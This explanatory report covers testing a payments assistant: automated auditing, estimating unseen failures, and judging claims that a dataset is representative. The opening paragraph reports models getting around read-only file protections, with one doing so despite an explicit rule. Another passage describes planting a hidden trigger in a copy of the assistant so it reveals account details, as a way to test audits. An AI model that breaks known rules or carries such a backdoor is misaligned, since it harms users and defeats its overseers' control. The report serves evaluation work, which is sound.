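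In the same study, all three models tested got around the protection on a read-only file in 87% to 94% of runs, but they may have thought that something was broken. Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit rule against changing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 runs. Only the second test gives good evidence that a model will break a rule it knows about.

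Lim and Neo had a person check 30 of the judge's verdicts. For two of the three behaviours, the person and the judge agreed on every case that could be decided. For the third, changing files when the user had only asked a question, they disagreed on three of ten cases. The judge counted edits to comments and notes, and the person didn't. Lim and Neo kept the judge's stricter reading because it matched their written definition. On the person's reading, nearly half of the flagged runs wouldn't have counted.

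They also found runs in which the model never had a chance to misbehave. One scenario was supposed to leave a colleague's login details where the model could find them, but in some runs the auditor never revealed them. If the details appeared in only half the runs, a 2% misuse rate across all runs would mean a 4% rate in the runs where misuse was possible. The payments company should record whether each test included the temptation it was designed to present.

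Another common fault of adaptive searches, which use each result to choose the next test, is that an early success can pull them towards similar strategies, as *CART* (2026) notes in its study of one such system. That search also favours risks that its source material covers well. A hundred discovered failures might therefore all be versions of the same one. To measure what a search misses, the company could plant a fault and see whether the search finds it. For example, it could train a copy of its assistant to reveal account details under one unusual condition. *AuditBench* (2026) similarly tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours.

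### What driving research shows

Feng and colleagues took this kind of search further for self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), training simulated drivers to create dangerous situations around a test car. Most moments of driving are uneventful and teach such a system nothing about crashes, so Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They also corrected for how much more dangerous the artificial traffic was, so the tests still estimated the crash rate in ordinary traffic. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. A gain of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

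When dangerous events are extremely rare, almost all the available data contain no information about them, which makes it hard both to train a system to handle them and to test whether it can. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity".

These gains are hard to reproduce when testing conversations. A traffic situation consists largely of positions and speeds, and engineers can measure how often different combinations occur on real roads. They need those frequencies to correct for making the tests more dangerous than real driving. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for conversations, or a reliable probability for a message that no customer has sent yet. Crashes are also usually easy to identify, whereas experts can disagree about whether a reply was harmful.

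A self-driving car can also have defined operating conditions, such as certain roads and weather. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that defining these conditions isn't enough, because somebody or something has to keep the car from operating outside them. Similarly, a payments assistant can refuse to discuss medicine, but it has to recognise a medical question in any form. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but leaves attacks on a vehicle's security to another standard. For a payments assistant, people trying to cause harm are one of the main reasons to search for dangerous situations.

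The analogy works best for the narrow parts of the assistant that resemble a machine. A transfer has an amount, a recipient, a limit and a sequence of checks, and the company can simulate all of them. It could search thousands of combinations for one that lets money leave without approval, and software could determine with certainty whether a transfer had gone through unapproved.

### Estimating what remains unseen

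At some point the company has to decide whether to keep searching. ISO 21448 puts this question in terms of "the likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario" that leads to hazardous behaviour, as quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate a similar likelihood, which he credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose the company audits 1,000 transcripts, each of which shows at most one type of failure, and 18 types appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next transcript will show a new type is

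$$\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{18}{1{,}000}=1.8\%,$$

where $N$ is the number of transcripts and $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. To see why, imagine setting aside one transcript and asking whether it shows a type that is absent from the other 999. This is true for exactly 18 of the 1,000 transcripts. If the next transcript comes from the same source, its chance of showing something new should be about the same.

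The calculation doesn't use types seen many times or transcripts with no failures. If one other type appeared exactly twice, a common approximation gives the estimate a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 2.7%.

The 1.8% is the combined probability of everything still unseen. It doesn't measure how many types of failure remain unseen or how harmful they might be. For example, if there were 200 types of failure, each occurring in 1 of 10,000 transcripts, we would expect to see about 18 of them exactly once in 1,000 transcripts. About 181 would remain undiscovered, and one of those could be the leak of account details that the company fears most.

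The estimate also applies only to the process that produced the transcripts. If they were a random sample of last month's conversations, about 1.8% of similar conversations would contain a new type of failure, or 18,000 a month. If they came from Petri, 1.8% is the chance that one more Petri run with the same target, auditor, judge and starting instructions will show a new type of failure, and it doesn't measure how often customers would encounter one. Changing the auditor's instructions or giving the assistant a new tool could uncover a new family of failures.

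An adaptive search breaks the assumption even without such changes, because each transcript depends on the earlier ones. Suppose that after 300 transcripts the search finds a way to get a transfer limit raised, and it spends the other 700 on variations. It might finish with only three types seen once, which gives an estimate of 0.3%. This estimate is low because the search stopped looking elsewhere. The company should calculate the estimate from runs planned in advance, and then try a different method. If a human red team finds mostly new types, the first search had run out of failures that its method could find, while others remained.

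The company also has to fix its list of types before counting. Suppose it finds three false claims about transfers, one each in English, Spanish and Tagalog. They add nothing to $N_1$ if the company counts them as one type, because that type has been seen three times, but they add three if it counts each language separately.

### Admitting a found case to the dataset

An alarming transcript needs checking before it becomes a test case. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes how researchers chose 117 instructions that had led computer-operating agents to do unintended harm. The original version of each task had to produce no harm, so that the change in wording was clearly responsible, and the altered version had to cause harm consistently. People then read the full record of the agent's actions and rated the severity of the harm.

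The payments company shouldn't require consistency for everything, though the requirement makes sense when a dataset is for comparing models. A message that makes the assistant reveal someone's account details in 1% of replies is worth keeping. Instead of setting a minimum rate, the company can record the rate it measured. The record for one such case might look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
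| Case number | F-031 |
| Origin | Automated auditor, instructions version 2; not a real customer |
| Situation | A caller is telling the customer how to move money |
| Same request without the caller | 0 failures in 50 replies |
| With the caller | 9 failures in 50 new replies |
| Human check | Two fraud specialists confirmed the failures and rated them severe |
| Family | Caller gives instructions (six related cases) |
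| Chance of selection | Unknown |
| Purpose | Challenge set |

The 50 replies with the caller exclude the reply that first drew attention to the case, because that reply was certain to be a failure. The family field marks the seven versions as one problem so that they aren't mistaken for separate problems. Because the company doesn't know how likely the case was to be selected, it leaves the case out of any estimate of how often the assistant fails, as it does with its regression set.

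The company can still use the case to get such an estimate. It could search last month's log for conversations in which a customer mentions instructions from a caller. Suppose it finds 400, replays a random 200, and sees 12 failures. That is 6%, or about 24 failures a month among the conversations the search finds. The 18% rate for F-031 was higher, as we might expect, because an auditor worked to make that case as likely as possible to cause a failure.

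## Judging a claim that a dataset is representative

The payments company knows that 18% isn't the failure rate for real customers, because it has the record of how case F-031 came about. Outsiders usually see only a summary. Suppose a bank is considering licensing the assistant, and the company claims in its brochure that "the assistant is 98% safe across all customers", citing a representative dataset. The bank can't judge this claim yet, because a dataset can only represent a stated population and the brochure doesn't specify one.

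### What to ask for

The bank needs eight facts. The table shows answers that would be too vague beside answers that the company could give.

| What to disclose | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Population and dates | "All customers" | Conversations with free customers, October 5 to November 1, 2026 |
| Frame and exclusions | "Production data" | The stored log, which lacks business and enterprise conversations (10% of traffic) |
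| Selection method | "A diverse sample" | Random draws within each risk level; nobody removed cases afterwards |
| Tags and their error | "Tagged by risk" | People confirmed the classifier's severe flags; the classifier misses about 10% of severe conversations |
| Cases per slice | "1,000 cases" | 600 routine, 200 sensitive, 200 severe; 30 of the 1,000 in Tagalog |
| Weights | "A weighted average" | 97%, 2.9% and 0.1%, the risk levels' shares of free traffic |
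| Grader accuracy | "A validated grader" | People confirmed all 42 failures, then re-read 300 random routine conversations that the grader had passed and found no more |
| Situations not tested | No answer | Photographs, deliberate attacks, outages |

None of these answers reveals what any customer wrote. The company could also share a file with one row per case, giving its tags, weight and verdict, so the bank could recalculate the failure rate itself. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft guidance suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual test items as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The payments company couldn't publish its customers' conversations, but it might let the bank's staff read some under supervision.

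Published research often omits such facts too. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Missing information doesn't prove a dataset is bad, but the bank shouldn't assume the missing facts are favourable.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union will legally require representative data for high-risk systems. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and testing data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A provider that tested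 a system for Chile only on Spanish from Spain would find this hard to satisfy.

Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data represent and to identify gaps that prevent compliance. They have to look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The payments assistant's bad answers in Tagalog could have this effect by driving away Tagalog-speaking customers, which would shrink their share of the next log. Several datasets together can meet the standard, so a provider could supplement a random sample with a separate set for a small group. If developing a system doesn't involve training a model, these rules apply only to its testing data.

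Reviewers should read the article itself, because the Commission's short summary omits the qualifications on "representative" and "free of errors". The Commission notes that its summaries aren't legally binding.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. The National Law Review gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. The law firm Garrigues gives August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about refunds probably isn't high-risk, but one that assesses customers' creditworthiness might be.

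### Guidance from NIST and the international network

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, written mainly for technical staff but also useful to people who buy AI systems. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. For reporting, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and qualify their claims.

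NIST seems not to have published a final version by early December 2026. In November it released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers a different kind of study, one that measures how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from its new testing programme, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

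The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had tested two models in ten languages, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the network's first best-practice document. According to the document, outside evaluators who use existing tests should define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they have left out, and consider how well a test covers the relevant tasks. When they test a model for a customer-facing application, the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty should be close to those in real use.

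The document also recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. This is good advice, but it may not be enough when failures are rare. At a 2% failure rate, 200 random conversations would include about four failures. A grader that misses half of all failures could still catch all four by chance, so evaluators should add known failures to the check.

However, the document would be of limited use to the bank. It mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely models are to behave in a certain way, which is what "98% safe" describes.

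### Test data for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes into much more detail about test data in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit to market a medical device that uses AI. Under the draft, manufacturers should provide the names of the clinical sites, the dates of collection, the rules for including and excluding patients, and the size and limitations of each dataset. They should also explain how the data represent the intended patients, including their disease severity, age, sex and ethnicity, and the equipment that recorded the data.

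The draft also treats the correct answers as uncertain. If clinicians supplied the answers, the manufacturer should report how many took part, their qualifications, what information they saw, and how much they disagreed. If a manufacturer uses synthetic data, it should explain how it generated the data and why they suit the purpose.

The FDA also wants test data to be independent of development. The data should generally come from clinical sites that weren't used for development, and developers shouldn't have access to them. In one of the FDA's examples, every melanoma picture in a set of skin images includes a ruler. A model could learn to recognise the ruler instead of the disease, and test images with the same flaw would make it look accurate. The payments company would have a similar problem if one specialist wrote all its fraud cases for training and testing and always used the phrase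 "safe account". The bank should therefore add a ninth question about whether developers used the test cases to improve the assistant.

Cleaning can also make a test too easy. The FDA says manufacturers should process test data only in ways that reflect the data the device will receive in use. For example, if the live assistant receives garbled messages, the test should include them.

The FDA's guidance is non-binding and still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising this guidance and drafting advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

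### Groups that an average can hide

In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society groups supported the aims of NIST's draft but criticised how little guidance it gives on discrimination. The NFHA had tested the draft on language models that recommend homes, looking for racial bias and "steering", which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A well-run evaluation can still miss the worst harms if nobody chose to measure them.

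The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare to test for two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means the system responds differently to identical requests from members of different protected groups. The payments company could test for this by sending the same message under different names. This test doesn't require a representative sample.

*Disparate impact* means that outcomes are worse for one group, even if the system applies the same rules to everyone. Suppose 5% of the payments assistant's conversations are with blind customers who use screen readers, and the assistant fails in 8% of these and 1.7% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 2.0%. A dataset with the right shares of languages, risk levels and customer tiers would still support the "98% safe" figure and hide the higher failure rate for blind customers.

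To find it, the company would have to know which customers are blind, and many companies don't record this. The letter asks for separate results for each protected group but doesn't explain how evaluators should find out who belongs to each one. Evaluators could recruit volunteers from a group, but these volunteers may differ from its other members.

The NFHA also found that people reading the raw data noticed invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The groups therefore ask for human review, attempts to provoke failures, and monitoring after release.

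NIST had said that it didn't plan to publish the comments, and it doesn't seem to have replied to this letter publicly. When it released the draft, it acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. That reasonably defends the draft's narrow scope, but it doesn't address the groups' main criticism, which is about what evaluators should measure. The groups ask for several "requirements", but NIST could only recommend them in voluntary guidance.

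### How far can anyone check "sufficiently"?

Article 10 doesn't specify how many cases or which groups are sufficient. The FDA uses the same word when it recommends that test data sufficiently represent the intended patients. Some vagueness is unavoidable because the amount of data needed depends on the decision.

Suppose the bank will reject the assistant if it might fail in more than 5% of Tagalog conversations. Thirty random Tagalog conversations without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, so they aren't enough, but 59 without a failure would be. If the bank could tolerate a failure rate of 10%, 30 would be enough. A reviewer can check whether the data are sufficient once someone has stated the largest acceptable failure rate and the groups it applies to.

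It is harder to check the effect of conversations that are missing from the log, but the bank can calculate how bad they would have to be to change its decision. If the data cover a share $c$ of conversations and the failure rate there is $p$, the overall rate stays below a limit $T$ only if the rate in the missing conversations is below

$$\frac{T-cp}{1-c}.$$

"98% safe", after rounding, means a failure rate of at most 2.5%. The company's data cover 90% of conversations, with a failure rate of 2.1%, so the claim holds if the missing business and enterprise conversations have a failure rate of up to about 6%. The bank can then ask whether 6% is plausible, given that these customers can use tools that free customers can't. If the data covered only 40% of conversations, the limit for the missing ones would be 2.8%, and the claim would depend mostly on untested conversations.

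An independent auditor could check more than the bank can. Recital 67 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets providers use certified services to verify data governance and dataset integrity. An auditor with access to the log could repeat the random draw, count the exclusions and regrade some of the cases, but couldn't examine conversations that the company never stored. Under the same recital, the duty to have complete data shouldn't prevent providers from using techniques that protect privacy, so the law seems to allow some gaps.

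A company can also make almost any dataset representative by defining the population narrowly enough. The payments company's data might perfectly represent English-speaking free customers who agreed to storage, but the bank wants to know about its own customers. Article 10 guards against this by tying representativeness to the system's intended purpose. A reviewer should therefore compare the population in the disclosure with the people who will actually use the system.

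### Rewriting "98% safe across all customers"

The company's "98%" comes from a weighted failure rate of 2.1% in conversations with free customers. The table changes one thing in each row to show how facts missing from the brochure could make the claim false or misleading.

| Missing fact | Suppose that | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The assistant fails in 10% of business and enterprise conversations | The overall failure rate is 2.9% |
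| Exclusions | The company removed garbled messages, which make up 5% of conversations, and the assistant fails on 20% of them | The failure rate for free customers is 3.0% |
| Unit | The 2.1% is the share of bad replies, and each conversation has five replies | About 10% of conversations contain a bad reply, if failures are independent |
| Weights | The tiers' failure rates are 5%, 2% and 1%, and the company weighted them by revenue | The failure rate per conversation is 4.7% |
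| Grader accuracy | The grader misses a third of failures | The failure rate for free customers is 3.1% |
| Slices | The assistant fails in 10% of Tagalog conversations, while the average stays the same | The assistant is only 90% safe for Tagalog speakers |

A rise in the failure rate from 2.1% to 3.1% means nearly 50% more failures, but it may look small when reported as a fall from 98% to 97% safe.

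The word "safe" is also a problem, because it doesn't distinguish a misquoted fee from the loss of someone's savings. In their comment on NIST's draft, the Princeton University researchers recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average. They used a language model to check transcripts from a customer-service benchmark for broken rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure across all the models, which the final accuracy scores alone wouldn't have shown. They also point out that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the system's work but too low when it acts alone. The bank should therefore ask whether anyone reviews the assistant's actions before money moves.

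The company's data can support this claim:

> From October 5 to November 1, 2026, the assistant gave an unacceptable answer in an estimated 2.1% of conversations with free customers (95% interval: roughly 1% to 3.5%). The company drew 1,000 stored conversations at random within three risk levels and weighted the results by each level's share of traffic. Among conversations its classifier identified as severe, meaning a wrong answer could cost someone their savings, the failure rate was about 10% (6% to 15%). The grader may have missed failures in up to 1% of the routine conversations it passed. These results don't cover business or enterprise customers, photographs, deliberate attacks or outages. The sample included too few Tagalog conversations to estimate their failure rate reliably.

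From this, the bank would learn that about one in ten severe conversations goes wrong, that the company hasn't tested the assistant on any business account, and that the bank's own customers aren't part of the population. Before signing a contract, the bank could draw a random sample of questions from its own support log, have the assistant answer them, and ask its fraud team to grade the replies.
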